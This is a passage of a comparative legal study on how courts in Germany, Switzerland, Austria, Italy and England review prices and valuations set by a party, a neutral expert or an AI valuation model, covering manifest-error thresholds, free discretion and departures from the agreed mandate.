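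Now suppose the system also received a score predicting how likely each customer was to switch supplier, and this customer's score was very low. Personalised pricing of this kind is meant to charge each consumer what that person is willing to pay, according to von Negenborn's *Ein unmoralisches Angebot?* (2025). The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Does It Really Cost* (2026) describes AI as increasingly determining the prices people see online.

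*Personalisierte Preise* (Metzger 2026) defines personalised pricing to exclude price differences that merely pass on differences in cost. The BGH draws a similar line, treating passing on costs as fair and extra profit as unfair. A price that is personalised in Metzger's sense is therefore hard to defend under a power that exists to pass on costs.

If the score raised the price from €109 to €118, it explains the overcharge, but €118 would be too high whatever the reason. The score matters more when the price is within the fair range. Suppose this customer pays €109 and customers who seem likely to leave pay €106. Both prices are fair if judged by the result alone. But a customer's reluctance to switch has nothing to do with the supplier's costs, so she can argue that an irrelevant motive decided her price.

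The supplier can plausibly reply that companies have always offered discounts to customers who threaten to leave, and that nobody here pays more than the costs justify. This is convincing if costs rose by €9 for every customer. But if they rose by only €7.50, and the system charged loyal customers €9 more and those likely to leave €6 more, the reply fails because the loyal customers would be paying for the others' discount.

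Even if she proves the irrelevant motive, she may gain little. In the 2011 rail decision, the BGH described the court's task as reducing an unfair charge to the amount that is still fair, and she is already paying that amount. She would benefit financially only if a court gave her the €106 as well.

German courts do not yet appear to have decided such a case under section 315. Metzger discusses whether section 315 could apply by analogy to personalised prices where no contract grants a power to set them. Courts have drawn this analogy where a customer had no real alternative to the other side's price. A customer who could switch but does not has a weaker case for it, so the analogy will rarely help the ordinary online shopper. Competition law may help if the seller dominates its market. In the BGH's *Stationspreissystem II* (2020), a dominant rail company abused its position by charging some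 competitors different prices for comparable services without an objective reason.

### The UNIDROIT rule for one party's price

A price set by one party is harder to challenge under Article 5.1.7(2) of the UNIDROIT Principles (2016) than under German law, because a court replaces it only if it is "manifestly unreasonable". But the UNIDROIT rule applies "notwithstanding any contract term to the contrary", whereas the parties can displace the German duty to choose fairly, which is only a presumption.

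Trans-Lex's *Fixing of price by one of the parties* (2016), part of a University of Cologne collection of principles of international business law, contains a very similar rule with a short commentary. The party that sets the price has some discretion, and the rule applies only if the price is "manifestly" unreasonable, meaning obviously so. The commentary derives the rule from good faith and explains that the parties cannot exclude it because it protects the party with no say in the price.

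Under the UNIDROIT rule, the tariff of €118 would probably stand. It is about 8 per cent above the €109 that the costs justify, and a court could hardly call that obviously unreasonable if other suppliers charge similar amounts. The switching score would also matter less, because the article has no separate test for irrelevant motives. The rule may be acceptable between two companies that negotiated the power and can watch each other's prices. It is much less suitable for household tariffs, because an AI system could add a few per cent to thousands of bills without any single bill looking obviously wrong.

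## Manifest inequity: reviewing a choice made by a neutral third party

Suppose the heating contract had left the tariff to an independent energy consultant instead of the supplier. If the consultant had set €118 when costs justified only €109, the customer would very probably have to pay it, because an excess of 8 per cent is far too small to count as manifest inequity under German law.

The Italian Civil Code combines the test of manifest inequity with manifest incorrectness, its counterpart for findings of fact, in the phrase "manifestly inequitable or erroneous". The difficult word in both tests is "manifest", which can mean that an error is large or that it is easy to see.

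### Why a neutral outsider gets more room

The Principles of European Contract Law (PECL) allow courts to review a price set by a third party, and their official commentary justifies this as consistent with reviewing a price set by one of the parties. Kleinschmidt rejects that reasoning because a third party has far less scope for abuse. He bases the review on the submission agreement instead, presuming that most people who sign one would not want to be bound by a grossly unreasonable result. On his view, a gross misvaluation is one way of exceeding the third party's mandate.

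If the limit comes from what the parties wanted, they can also remove it. OLG Nürnberg (2024), a higher regional court, dealt with such a clause in a land dispute. Contracts of 1971 and 2002 obliged the landowners to sell the land to the company that held the building rights. If the two sides could not agree on a price, each had to obtain a valuation, and they accepted the average in advance "as the final sale price". The city's valuation committee arrived at €3.35 million and the landowners' valuer at €11.2 million, so the average was €7.275 million. The company said the higher valuation was full of errors and asked the court to set the price.

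The court refused because section 319(1) is a default rule, and the parties had excluded it, even for a manifestly incorrect valuation, by calling the average "final". The Reichsgericht had held in 1935 that people normally give up this protection only if they know they have it. But that case concerned settlers and a farmer who had apparently signed without legal advice, while the Nuremberg clause had gone before a notary twice and the company's group employed many lawyers. The court also thought the clause was even-handed, because nobody could know in advance whom a bad valuation would favour.

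Two well-advised companies could therefore bind themselves to a valuation model's output even if it turned out to be absurd. A shopkeeper who agreed without advice that the output would be "final" would have a good argument that she never gave up her right to have it reviewed. The argument from even-handedness also fails if one side has used the model before and knows which way it tends to err.

The European Commission proposed the Common European Sales Law in 2011 as an optional EU law, but it never came into force. It would have stopped businesses from excluding this review to a consumer's disadvantage. Kleinschmidt opposed the ban. He thought the ordinary control of unfair standard terms protects consumers more precisely, because it leaves alone a clause that a consumer really negotiated.

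### "Immediately", but after thorough examination

In *Offenbar unrichtiges Schiedsgutachten*, the case about car values from a data line, the BGH defined manifest incorrectness in two sentences that are hard to reconcile. The first requires obvious errors that distort the overall result and are apparent to a competent, unbiased observer, "even if only after thorough examination". Under the second, a report is manifestly incorrect only if it grossly violates good faith and such an observer would notice its incorrectness "immediately". An error that takes a specialist three weeks to find seems to meet the first test but not the second.

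The same problem arose in Austria, where the Supreme Court (OGH, 1966) adopted the "immediately" formula, which goes back to a Reichsgericht judgment of 1942. Thirty years later, the OGH (1996) repeated the formula but warned against putting too much weight on how quickly or easily an error can be recognised. An expert may need to examine a complicated case at length and in detail. The test is whether an expert who has mastered the material would then condemn the report "without hesitation".

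This is the best way to read the German formula too. "Immediately" then describes how certain the expert is at the end of the examination, not how long the examination took. The BGH's own case fits this reading. The dealer alleged that the computed prices were far from market prices and that an expert would see this at least after thorough examination. The appeal court had treated such prices as manifestly incorrect, and the BGH did not object.

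An expert may need weeks to reconstruct what data an AI valuation model received and how it treated them. If the expert finds that the model counted the company's debts as assets, the length of the search should not be a reason to uphold the price. But if competent valuers still disagree after the same search about whether the model's discount rate was suitable, the price stands.

### Large errors and obvious errors

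Even with the question of time settled, "manifest" could mean two things. A decision could be set aside because the inequity is large, meaning the result is too far from what the parties could reasonably expect, or because it is obvious, meaning anyone competent can see that the decision is wrong. Suppose the fair price of the shares is €5 million and the valuation model makes one of three mistakes.

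| Model's price | Mistake | If size counts | If obviousness counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3.5 million | It leaves out the factory, as the first page shows | Falls | Falls |
| €3.5 million | A hidden flaw, which only a full second valuation at trial brings to light | Falls | Stands |
| €4.9 million | An adding-up mistake on the first page | Stands | Falls |

Under the BGH's formula, the error must be obvious and must distort the overall result, so the €4.9 million price would stand in Germany. Kleinschmidt reports that Italian lawyers emphasise obviousness, that Belgian lawyers lean the same way and that Austrian lawyers combine both requirements.

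The European model rules do not settle whether the test concerns the size of an error or its obviousness. The text of the PECL refers to a "grossly unreasonable" term, which suggests size, while the official commentary uses "manifestly unreasonable", which suggests obviousness. The UNIDROIT drafting group noticed the difference when it wrote the rule on prices set by one party. It replaced "grossly" with "manifestly" because it wanted to require only an error that a court could recognise without further investigation, not an especially serious one.

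Kleinschmidt argues that the test should depend on the size of the inequity. The parties want a result that ends their dispute as finally as possible but does not stray too far from what they expected, and only a test based on size serves both wishes. He also points out that "gross" refers to seriousness elsewhere in the PECL. He concedes that the test's Roman origin weighs against his view, because *manifestus* in Latin suggests something plain to see.

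Later scholarship on the Common European Sales Law took the opposite view. It read "grossly unreasonable" as a procedural test, under which the unreasonableness must be obvious, and rejected any quantitative measure. That argument concerned Article 74 of the draft, on terms set by one party, but Article 75 used the same words for third parties. An obviousness test is attractive because a judge with no expertise in valuation can dismiss most challenges early, without hearing two experts argue about the right price.

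For AI systems, the size of an error is a better measure than its obviousness. Outsiders can follow few of the steps in a learned model's calculation, so they can find few obvious mistakes, and a strict obviousness test would give the most protection to the models people understand least. A court can judge the size of an error without understanding the model by comparing the price it set with other evidence of value, though somebody has to pay for that evidence.

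### Why the UNIDROIT Principles leave this review out

The Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR), a later set of academic model rules, is based on the PECL and keeps their review for gross unreasonableness. The commentaries on both give clear arithmetical errors and grossly wrong valuations as examples. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a price set by a third party can be set aside only on general grounds, such as a breach of mandatory law or of the mandate. The official comment adds that fraud, threats or a gross disparity may allow a party to avoid the contract.

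According to Kleinschmidt, this difference is largely an accident of timing. When the UNIDROIT group discussed the question, the drafters of the PECL had provisionally decided against review. They saw third-party determination as close to arbitration, where courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds. The UNIDROIT group followed them by a narrow majority, but the drafters of the PECL later changed their minds.

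Both sides in the UNIDROIT group appealed to the needs of business. Some members argued that parties who hand over a decision accept the risk that it will be wrong. Others replied that business people still want a remedy when the decision is badly wrong. Kleinschmidt concludes that the drafting history does not support the idea that commerce needs a different rule from the one in the PECL.

The group also considered leaving the price in place and making the outsider pay damages, as English law does for negligent mistakes, but rejected this as too complicated. Kleinschmidt considers damages a poor substitute for review because they are unavailable if the outsider was not at fault or has validly limited his liability. They also leave one party with the cost of suing him and the risk that he cannot pay, although both parties chose him.

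If the vendor of an AI valuation model tested it carefully and excluded liability in its terms, a seller who receives €3.5 million for shares worth €5 million gets neither a new price nor damages. Parties who contract under the UNIDROIT Principles and use a model as their neutral third party should therefore write their own limit into the contract. For instance, they could agree that the model's price does not bind them if it differs from an agreed second valuation by more than 20 per cent.

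### A wrong method with a tolerable result

In the OGH's view, an expert report loses its binding effect only if its result is visibly incorrect. The report can still be binding if it starts from questionable documents, uses the wrong methods or contains arithmetical errors.

Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, gives a longer list of grounds in *BGE 71 II 294* (1945). An opinion can be set aside if it is obviously unjust, arbitrary, careless, defective or highly inequitable, or if it rests on a false factual basis. The claimant had an accident in January 1940, and after several doctors disagreed about his condition, he and his insurer agreed to let a panel of three doctors decide how far and for how long the accident had reduced his ability to work. The panel found no lifelong disability, and he challenged its opinion, arguing mainly that its reasons were inadequate.

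The Bundesgericht upheld the opinion. The panel had examined him thoroughly and stated its medical findings, and it did not have to discuss the earlier opinions one by one. The court added that the degree and likely duration of a disability are ultimately estimates that nobody can strictly prove right.

That remark explains why care sometimes matters more than the result. Cars and offices have markets, so a court can compare a valuation with actual prices. A forecast of how long a particular person will be unable to work has no such benchmark. If a model puts a policyholder's disability at 20 per cent and a doctor would have said 30, the judge has little basis for assessing the result but can still check whether the model received the right X-rays.

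Suppose the valuation model reads the balance sheet for the wrong year and by luck arrives at €4.9 million instead of €5 million. The price would stand in Austria. It would also stand under the BGH's formula, because the mistake barely changed the result. Under the wording of the 1945 Swiss judgment, the seller could object that the price rests on a false factual basis. That wording does not specify how much the false fact must have mattered, but a court would probably hesitate to reopen a price over a 2 per cent difference.

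Swiss law now has a shorter statutory list. Article 189(3) of the Civil Procedure Code makes an expert's findings of fact binding if the parties were free to dispose of the matter, nothing disqualified the expert, the report did not favour either party and it is not obviously incorrect (Pesch, Galli and Vischer, *Bei Schiedsgutachten herrscht weiterhin Rechtsunsicherheit*). The provision does not mention carelessness.

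The Bundesgericht has nevertheless kept one check on method. In the 2023 judgment that Pesch and colleagues discuss, an expert had drawn up the final account for a transfer of property companies and found that the buyer owed 5,278,812 Swiss francs. The courts first interpreted the parties' settlement themselves to see whether the expert had started from the right legal premises. His figure was binding because he had. If his premises had been wrong, the report would have counted as obviously incorrect, however accurate the arithmetic, and the court could not have relied on it without a correction.

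The same check applies to a model. If a share sale agreement requires the company to be valued as a going concern and the model calculates what the company's assets would fetch in a liquidation, it has not carried out the agreed valuation. The seller then does not need to prove that the price is 20 or 25 per cent too low.

### A rent that was 16 or 17 per cent too low

A long dispute over a former bank in central Munich shows how German courts use percentages. The tenant had converted the building into a rehabilitation and training centre and extended its lease from April 2016. The lease required a new rent at the market level, which an expert set by comparing the ground floor with gyms and therapy practices. The landlord thought he should have used office rents. It obtained its own valuation and claimed that the expert's rent differed from that figure by 40 per cent.

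The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2023) confirmed the threshold of 20 to 25 per cent that German lawyers often mention. Relying on a standard commentary, it held that a wrong estimate of the market rent is manifestly inequitable only if it deviates from the correct one by that much. The court's own expert arrived at a rent 15.77 or 17.15 per cent higher than the challenged rent, depending on whether a small technical room counted. Both figures were below 20 per cent, so the court upheld the rent.

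The court then examined manifest incorrectness separately. It asked whether the report was incomprehensible or impossible to check even for a specialist, or whether the expert had made serious procedural mistakes. The court thought the expert should have considered other uses of the ground floor that required no major rebuilding. But his narrower approach was defensible, so the mistake was not manifest.

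In OLG München's *Gewerberaummiete* (2025), the higher regional court dismissed the landlord's appeal but reasoned differently. A market rent is usually a range. The expert first had to find that range, which is fact-finding, and then choose one figure within it, which is a reasonable determination. Sections 317 to 319 therefore applied directly. The court added that judges cannot use evidence from another expert to replace a choice within the fair part of the range. If a model values the shares at between €4.2 million and €5.1 million and then sets the price at €4.5 million, a German court that accepts the range should leave the price alone.

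OLG München also held that an expert who misunderstands the contract and applies the wrong yardstick produces a manifestly inequitable result. The LG München I had been more lenient, forgiving what it considered a defensible mistake about the yardstick. The difference did not affect the outcome, because the higher court found that the expert had read the lease correctly. The tenant could use the premises only as a training and rehabilitation centre, and an option to extend the lease at the highest rent any user might pay would have been worth almost nothing. The landlord's 40 per cent figure was irrelevant because it came from a comparison with the wrong kind of use.

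The percentages are less precise than they look. The regional court stated the rule as a deviation from the correct rent but seems to have calculated the gap as a share of the expert's lower figure. The gap was only about 14 or 15 per cent of the rent the court thought correct. Near the limit, the choice of base can decide the case. If a car is worth €10,000 and the expert values it at €8,000, the gap is 20 per cent of the correct value but 25 per cent of the expert's figure.

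The higher court found the deviation too small without naming a percentage, so the band is only a guide. Commentators on Swiss insurance law suggest a lower band of 15 to 25 per cent, or 10 to 15 per cent when large sums are at stake.

The case also shows how much time and work it can take to measure the size of an error. The parties had agreed on an expert because, as the higher court put it, that is a quick, simple and inexpensive way to settle such differences. Their expert delivered his report in October 2016, but the appeal did not end until December 2025, more than four years after the disputed rental period had ended. The court's own expert first used the wrong valuation date and too small a floor area, and had to correct his opinion several times.

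### What a tolerance of 25 per cent lets through

A percentage limit works well against occasional large errors and badly against small errors that always favour the same side. A simple calculation shows how badly. Express each error as a percentage of the correct value, and assume that errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *b* be the average error, or tilt, and *s* the standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors spread around that average. With a tolerance of 25 per cent in either direction, the share of decisions outside the limit is

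Φ((−25 − *b*) / *s*) + 1 − Φ((25 − *b*) / *s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The table gives the results for four models, with a tolerance of 20 per cent for comparison.

| Tilt | Standard deviation | Outside a 25% tolerance | Outside a 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| None | 15% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 10% to one side | 10% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
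| 10% to one side | 5% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The second model is neutral but imprecise, and nearly one in ten of its decisions fall outside the limit. The third favours one side in about 84 per cent of cases, yet more than 93 per cent of its decisions stand. The fourth has the same tilt but is more precise, and almost all of its decisions stand. If developers make a model more precise without removing its tilt, its decisions are less likely to be overturned.

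Suppose the third model values cars that a dealer must buy back after their leases end, and its valuations are too high on average. The dealer buys 1,000 cars with a correct value of €20,000 each and pays about €2 million too much in total. Only about 67 valuations exceed the limit. Even if the dealer challenges all of them and a court reduces each price to the correct value, the dealer recovers about €390,000, roughly a fifth of its loss.

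Real errors need not follow a bell curve, and very large ones may be more common than it predicts. Courts also have to estimate the correct value, usually with the help of an expert who can be wrong too. If that expert's errors have a standard deviation of 10 per cent and are independent of the model's, the gap between the two valuations has a standard deviation of about 14 per cent. The first model in the table would then appear to exceed the 25 per cent limit in 7.7 per cent of cases instead of 1.2 per cent, although in most of those cases its actual error would be within the limit.

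A party who suspects a tilt should therefore challenge the model's neutrality instead of the size of each error. A steady tilt of 10 per cent, even an unintended one, undermines the assumption that the third party favours neither side. Article 189(3) of the Swiss code provides the clearest basis for this challenge, because it separately requires that the report did not favour a party, even if the report is not obviously incorrect. It is uncertain whether an unintended tilt counts as favouring a party. In Germany, the dealer could argue that a model the leasing company knew to be tilted in its favour was never the neutral third party whose judgment both sides had agreed to accept. If a court agreed, the dealer would no longer have to show a manifest error in each valuation.

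## Free discretion: what can still be reviewed

A dealer bound by the prices of a biased valuation model can still challenge the worst of them as manifestly inequitable. Parties give up this protection if they grant free discretion, which lets the person they choose decide however that person likes.

### What the parties give up

Suppose two sisters inherit twelve paintings and cannot agree on who should get which. They ask a family friend to divide the paintings as she likes. She gives one sister the four most valuable paintings because that sister always stopped to look at them. The other sister has no claim to a more equal division, since the sisters never asked for equal shares.

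If the friend declines, a judge could have the paintings valued, but a valuation would not show what the friend would have done with them. Section 319(2) of the German Civil Code therefore lets the contract fail when the third party makes no decision. The subsection contains no test for a decision that the third party has made.

Article 1349 of the Italian Civil Code covers both situations. The University of Cagliari's lecture notes *Oggetto e forma del contratto* explain that the parties may leave a term to the third party's *mero arbitrio*, or mere will. A party can then challenge the determination only by proving that the third party acted in bad faith. If the third party makes no determination and the parties cannot agree on a replacement, the contract is void.

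Both codes treat free discretion as the exception, so if a contract names a valuation model without specifying how much discretion the model has, a reasonable determination is required.

### The limits that remain

Suppose the seller and her partner let the accountant set the share price as he likes. The shares are worth €5 million and he chooses €3 million. The price binds her, although it would almost certainly fail the ordinary test. She can still challenge it on a few grounds.

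If the accountant also orders her to work for the company for five years, he exceeds his mandate, and she never agreed to accept that. Kleinschmidt points out that parties cannot use a third party to make a contract that the law would not let them make themselves. For example, the accountant could not require the buyer to pay half the price in undeclared cash.

Immorality is harder to prove. OLG Nürnberg's *Wirksamer Ausschluss der gerichtlichen Überprüfung eines Leistungsbestimmungsrechts* (2024), the appeal decision in the land dispute described above, required an especially serious breach of the valuer's duties, not just a mistake. The valuer must have worked so carelessly, for instance by making assertions at random, that he showed an unscrupulous disregard for the people relying on him. That valuer had to find the correct value. Someone with free discretion need not investigate at all,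 so carelessness alone would rarely meet this test.

The remaining ground for review is bad faith, as when the accountant takes a secret payment from the buyer. Italian law expressly includes this ground. In Germany, the seller would have to rely on the general rules on good faith, immorality and deceit.

### A fair price that binds even if it is wrong

Parties can also make a result binding without giving the third party any freedom. LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Bindungswirkung einer Gutachtervereinbarung* (2023), the trial judgment in the land dispute, explains that parties may change the decision standard, the review standard or both. The landowners and the company had changed only the review standard. Their valuers still had to find the market value, but neither side could challenge a wrong valuation in court.

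The company had first offered €2.768 million for the land. The owners replaced their first firm of valuers before it delivered a report. The resulting price of €7.275 million was more than twice the city committee's valuation of €3.35 million. Both reports used the wrong valuation date, and the company also alleged that the owners' valuer had treated three separate plots as one. The courts took no evidence on these errors, because even a manifestly wrong valuation would have counted towards the price.

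OLG Nürnberg dismissed the company's appeal on 29 November 2024 (14 U 2527/23). The BGH issued two orders in the case in September and November 2025, so anyone relying on the OLG's decision should check them first.

An exclusion of review and a grant of free discretion both protect gross errors, but they differ in other ways.

| | Free discretion | Fair decision, review excluded |
|---|---|---|
| What the third party owes | Any choice within the mandate | A fair or correct result |
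| A gross but honest error | Binds the parties | Binds the parties |
| Damages from a careless valuer | Hard to claim, as there was no duty to be fair | Possible |
| No decision | The contract fails | A court can probably step in |

Liability for damages mattered in the case before OLG Nürnberg, which pointed out that the company might be able to sue the owners' valuer if he had set the value too high. If the committee's figure was correct, the company's loss was €3.925 million. The company could not have brought such a claim if the contract had allowed the valuer to name any figure he liked.

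The word "final" does not always exclude review. In 1963 the BGH accepted a lower court's view that a manifestly wrong expert decision could still be set aside, although the parties had submitted to it unconditionally and did not want a court to settle the matter. In 1975 it said that every expert determination was open to review. OLG Nürnberg dismissed the 1975 decision as isolated and relied on a BGH judgment of 1972 that allows parties to exclude review by individual agreement. It also cited a Cologne judgment of 2009, which reasoned that "final" would have had no recognisable meaning unless it excluded review. Trial courts decide what such a clause means, so similar wording can lead to different results. Parties who want to be bound even by a manifestly wrong figure should say so explicitly.

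The Nuremberg judges also gave weight to the use of two neutral valuers whose figures were averaged, which partly protected each side against a mistake by either valuer. A clause that makes a single AI model's output "final" lacks this safeguard.

Averaging two models helps less than it seems if they learned from similar data. If each model's errors have standard deviation *s* and correlation *ρ* with the other's, the error of their average has standard deviation *s*√((1 + *ρ*)/2). When *s* is 20 per cent, averaging lowers the standard deviation to about 14 per cent if the errors are independent, but only to about 19 per cent if their correlation is 0.8.

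### Clauses that one side did not negotiate

Who wrote the clause also mattered in the LG Nürnberg-Fürth case. The owners called the 1971 clause standard terms, but the company denied imposing any. The court concluded that the parties had negotiated the clause individually, and held the company to it.

An online marketplace that writes "our valuation partner's AI decides freely and its decision is final" into its terms is in a much weaker position. The 1993 EU directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts lists clauses that may be unfair, including those that hinder consumers from going to court. Kleinschmidt reports that the German lawyer Friedrich Graf von Westphalen considers expert determination clauses incompatible with the directive when a business uses them against consumers. If he is right about ordinary expert determination, where a court can still correct gross errors, a clause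 granting free discretion must fail too.

The directive's example of a price left open until delivery is less useful to the consumer because it mentions only prices fixed by the seller. A business could try to avoid it by having an outside company run the model.

Kleinschmidt would make review compulsory only where a party had no real choice about the clause. The marketplace's clause should fail even on this narrower view, because a customer who has never heard of the valuation partner cannot have placed personal trust in its model.

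### Bad faith without a mind

The Italian rule refers to the third party's bad faith, but a model has no motives for a court to examine. Read literally, the rule would make an AI system's output harder to challenge than any human decision. A court can avoid this by looking at the people behind the system, as with knowledge and intention. For bad faith, the most important facts are how they designed the system, what they told it to do and why they chose it.

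The vendor of a valuation model may earn commission from buyers and tune the model to produce low prices. If the parties appointed the vendor as their third party, this is ordinary bad faith. The buyer may also instruct the model to value the company "cautiously" and hide that instruction from the seller. This deceives the seller, who can challenge the price on that ground whatever standard the model had to apply.

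The choice of system is more difficult. Suppose the buyer tests ten models on the company's accounts and proposes the one that produces the lowest price. Negotiators may look after their own interests, and a seller who could run the same tests has little to complain about. The seller has a stronger complaint if only the buyer had access to the accounts and he presented the model as a neutral choice. In its preliminary order, OLG Nürnberg said that if an exclusion of review will foreseeably harm one party, this strongly suggests that the other acted immorally. The same reasoning should apply to a grant of free discretion.

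A party can also run a model repeatedly and submit only the result it likes. The company in Nuremberg accused the owners of doing something similar when they changed valuers. OLG Nürnberg rejected the accusation because the first firm had never delivered a report, but made clear that the owners had no right to keep commissioning valuations until one suited them. A buyer can do this much faster with a model, which can be run 50 times in an afternoon, than with valuers, who take weeks to replace.

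If the model's prices vary around €5 million with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the lowest of 50 independent runs will be about €4.44 million on average. That is only 11 per cent too low, so it would probably pass even the manifest inequity test. The seller's best argument is that the buyer abused the procedure, and she needs a list of all the runs to prove it.

A deployer can be reckless as well as dishonest. If a model invents comparable sales, its report resembles one by a valuer who makes assertions at random. A vendor that had seen the model invent sales and still released the model's prices without checking them comes much closer to bad faith or immorality than one that had tested the model carefully and found no such problem.

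Some errors will escape review. If a human valuer sets prices 30 per cent too low for every seller, a court may infer that he favours buyers. A model could set the same low prices because of an unnoticed accident in its training data. Under free discretion the model's prices would stand, even though the sellers lose just as much.

### Which model the parties trusted

The sisters trusted one particular friend, so her neighbour could not have taken her place. Parties who give an AI system free discretion may be trusting a particular version whose results they tested, a named model in whatever version is current, or the company that provides it. The contract should specify which, because this determines what happens when the system changes.

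If the parties trusted version 3 of a model, a price from version 4 comes from a decision-maker they did not appoint, but if they trusted the provider to use whatever model it thinks best, that price binds them. If the contract refers only to "an AI valuation", it is hard to find any personal trust, and a court should probably read the clause as requiring a reasonable determination.

German consumer law shows how these choices can conflict with a provider's duties. According to the English translation of the Civil Code published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, supplying a different digital product from the one owed counts as a defect, but the trader must also supply the updates, including security updates, that keep the product in line with the contract. These rules apply between a consumer and the trader who supplies the product, and do not decide whether a price binds two parties to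 a sale. But they may require a provider to update a model that the parties to a sale wanted to freeze. Those parties could agree that security fixes leave the decision-maker the same but retraining changes it.

Providers also withdraw old versions. In a 1971 case cited by OLG Nürnberg, the parties had named a public price authority that ceased to exist when a new building law took effect. A court could fill that gap. But if parties grant free discretion to version 3 alone, and the provider withdraws it before it sets a price, the contract normally ends.

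### Small bills and large ones

Free discretion makes most sense for small, frequent decisions between parties who know the system. Suppose two online shops share a warehouse and let a named model divide their joint delivery bills. The average bill is €40, and the model's errors favour neither shop and have a standard deviation of €8. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out over 200 bills, and the total error has a standard deviation of about €113, or 1.4 per cent of the €8,000 billed. Neither shop would pay an expert to check a single bill, so they lose very little by giving up review.

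Kleinschmidt gives a legal argument for respecting their choice. Two people may authorise the same agent to conclude a contract between them, and no court then applies a special fairness test to its terms. Some lawyers object that when an outsider fixes a term, the parties lack the protection that bargaining normally gives. He answers that the parties protect themselves when they decide whether to submit to the outsider's decision. This is convincing for two shops that tried the model for a month before they signed.

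The argument against free discretion is that the shops gain almost nothing from it. If the model had to decide reasonably, they would still not litigate over €40, and a court would uphold most of its decisions. Granting free discretion does protect gross errors, which neither shop should want. If the model consistently favours one shop by 10 per cent of each bill, the other loses €800 over the same 200 bills and cannot claim the money back unless there was bad faith.

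The comparison with the family friend is also weak, because the sisters know her character and she would risk two friendships by abusing their trust. A model risks nothing, and the shops know it only from its past results.

Free discretion therefore suits matters of taste, such as a model's choice between two logos, better than it suits prices and values. For the delivery bills, the shops could require a fair division, exclude review of any bill under €100 and let either shop stop using the model at a month's notice. They would avoid disputes over small sums, and a shop that noticed a bias against it could leave before it lost much.

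## Expert determination in English law: the mandate and manifest error

In English law, an ordinary agreement to accept an expert's decision as final makes gross but honest errors binding, because the judge mainly compares what the expert did with what the parties asked for. Under German law, the two shops would need a special clause to make such errors by a model binding.

This approach is fairly recent. Until the mid-1970s, a material mistake was enough to overturn an English valuation (Saidov, 2019, *Challenging a Third-Party Expert Determination*). The courts then accepted that valuers could be liable for negligence, which gave a disappointed party someone else to sue. Lord Denning reconsidered the old cases, and in *Campbell v Edwards* (1976) he held that an honest valuation binds the people who agreed to it even if the valuer made a mistake, though fraud or collusion would still invalidate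 it.

### A certificate without reasons

The Court of Appeal set out the modern method in *Jones v Sherwood Services plc* (1992). In February 1987 Sherwood had agreed to buy all the shares in Corporate Technology Group. The valuation depended on the amount of certain sales, which an independent accountant would decide if the two sides' accountants could not agree. The contract, as quoted in Estates Gazette's *Jones and others v Sherwood Computer Services plc*, made his determination "conclusive and final and binding for all purposes". The two sides' accountants disagreed about which transactions to count. The expert firm certified Sherwood's figure and gave no reasons. The sellers sued, and Sherwood asked the court to strike out their claim.

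Sherwood won. Lord Justice Dillon first worked out what the parties had referred to the expert, and then what kind of mistake he was alleged to have made. If an expert values the wrong number of shares, or shares in the wrong company, the result does not bind the parties, because he has not done what they appointed him to do. In a 1971 case, an expert also departed from his instructions by valuing machinery himself when he had been told to employ a specialist valuer. The expert in Sherwood's case had done precisely the job the parties gave him, so his certificate bound the sellers whether or not it gave reasons.

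*Macro v Thompson* (1996) was the opposite kind of case. The valuer had to price shares in one company from that company's assets, but he used another company's assets. Saidov approves of the judge's distinction between using the right company's assets, which requires no judgement, and deciding which sales to count, which does. The parties accept the risk that the expert's judgement about the sales is poor.

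If the valuation model in the share sale misjudges which orders are likely to be cancelled and returns €4.5 million without giving reasons, an English court would hold the seller to that price. The price would not bind the seller if someone had uploaded a sister company's accounts to the model.

### A better test than the agreed one

In *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), an independent inspector had to determine the quality of 25,000 tonnes of gasoil. The sale contract named a test method, but the inspector used another, which *Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter* describes as customary at the place of loading. The Court of Appeal held that the result did not bind the parties, even though his test was more accurate than the agreed one.

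"A mistake is one thing; a departure from instructions quite another." The parties have agreed to accept mistakes the expert makes while carrying out the instructions, but not the result of a different test. Once a court finds a material departure, it does not ask whether the departure changed the result, and on the majority's view almost any departure is material unless it is trivial. The trial judge had reasoned that if the effect on the result mattered, the court would have to try the facts, and the parties had chosen a final determination to avoid such a trial.

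Lord Justice Dyson defined a material departure differently, as one that the parties would reasonably have regarded as enough to invalidate the result. A departure that clearly could not affect the outcome would therefore not count. His test is fairer to a winner who faces a purely technical objection. The majority's test is easier to apply, but it gives a party who dislikes the result a good reason to search the expert's work for any deviation.

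### The wrong mapping program

On 28 May 1999, two years before *Veba*, the High Court decided a case involving a change of software. According to CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc*, Shell, Enterprise and others were exploring and producing oil in adjacent areas of the North Sea. They shared the costs and proceeds in agreed proportions that reflected their interests in the field, and their agreement provided for three revisions of those proportions. An expert was to settle anything the companies could not agree on.

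The contract required a particular computer mapping package, which Saidov names as Z-Map Plus, but the expert used a different one to map the seabed during the second revision. The case summary *Shell UK Ltd et al v Enterprise Oil plc* calls the substitute "almost equivalent". Enterprise argued that the determination did not bind it.

The judge followed *Jones v Sherwood* and asked whether the departure was material. He looked at its potential effect on the result or on the process, including the parties' ability to manage the procedure as the contract intended. He thought a court must be able to apply the test when the error first comes to light, probably in the expert's first formal document, because the error's actual effect might not emerge until much later.

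Enterprise's software was not compatible with the expert's package, so Enterprise would have had to guess at his macros (small stored routines that automate steps in a program) and parameter settings. It therefore could not duplicate his work closely enough to check it. The judge held that this made the departure material and that the determination was not binding.

It was enough for Enterprise to show that the substitute program had made the expert's work harder to check. Enterprise did not have to prove that it had lost any oil as a result.

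### When the model changes after the contract

Extending the reasoning about mapping software to AI models takes only a small inference. Suppose the share sale agreement names version 3 of the valuation model, and the vendor replaces it with version 4 before the valuation. Version 4 is more accurate, but under *Veba* that is no defence. If the seller prepared by running version 3 on the accounts and has no access to version 4, she is also in Enterprise's position. If somebody later runs version 3 and gets the same €4.5 million, that is irrelevant on the majority's reasoning in *Veba*, but on Lord Justice Dyson's test the price might stand.

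Using version 4 is not a departure from instructions if the contract refers to the vendor's current model. If the contract requires only "an AI valuation", choosing the model is part of the job. A poor choice is then a mistake, and the valuation still binds both sides.

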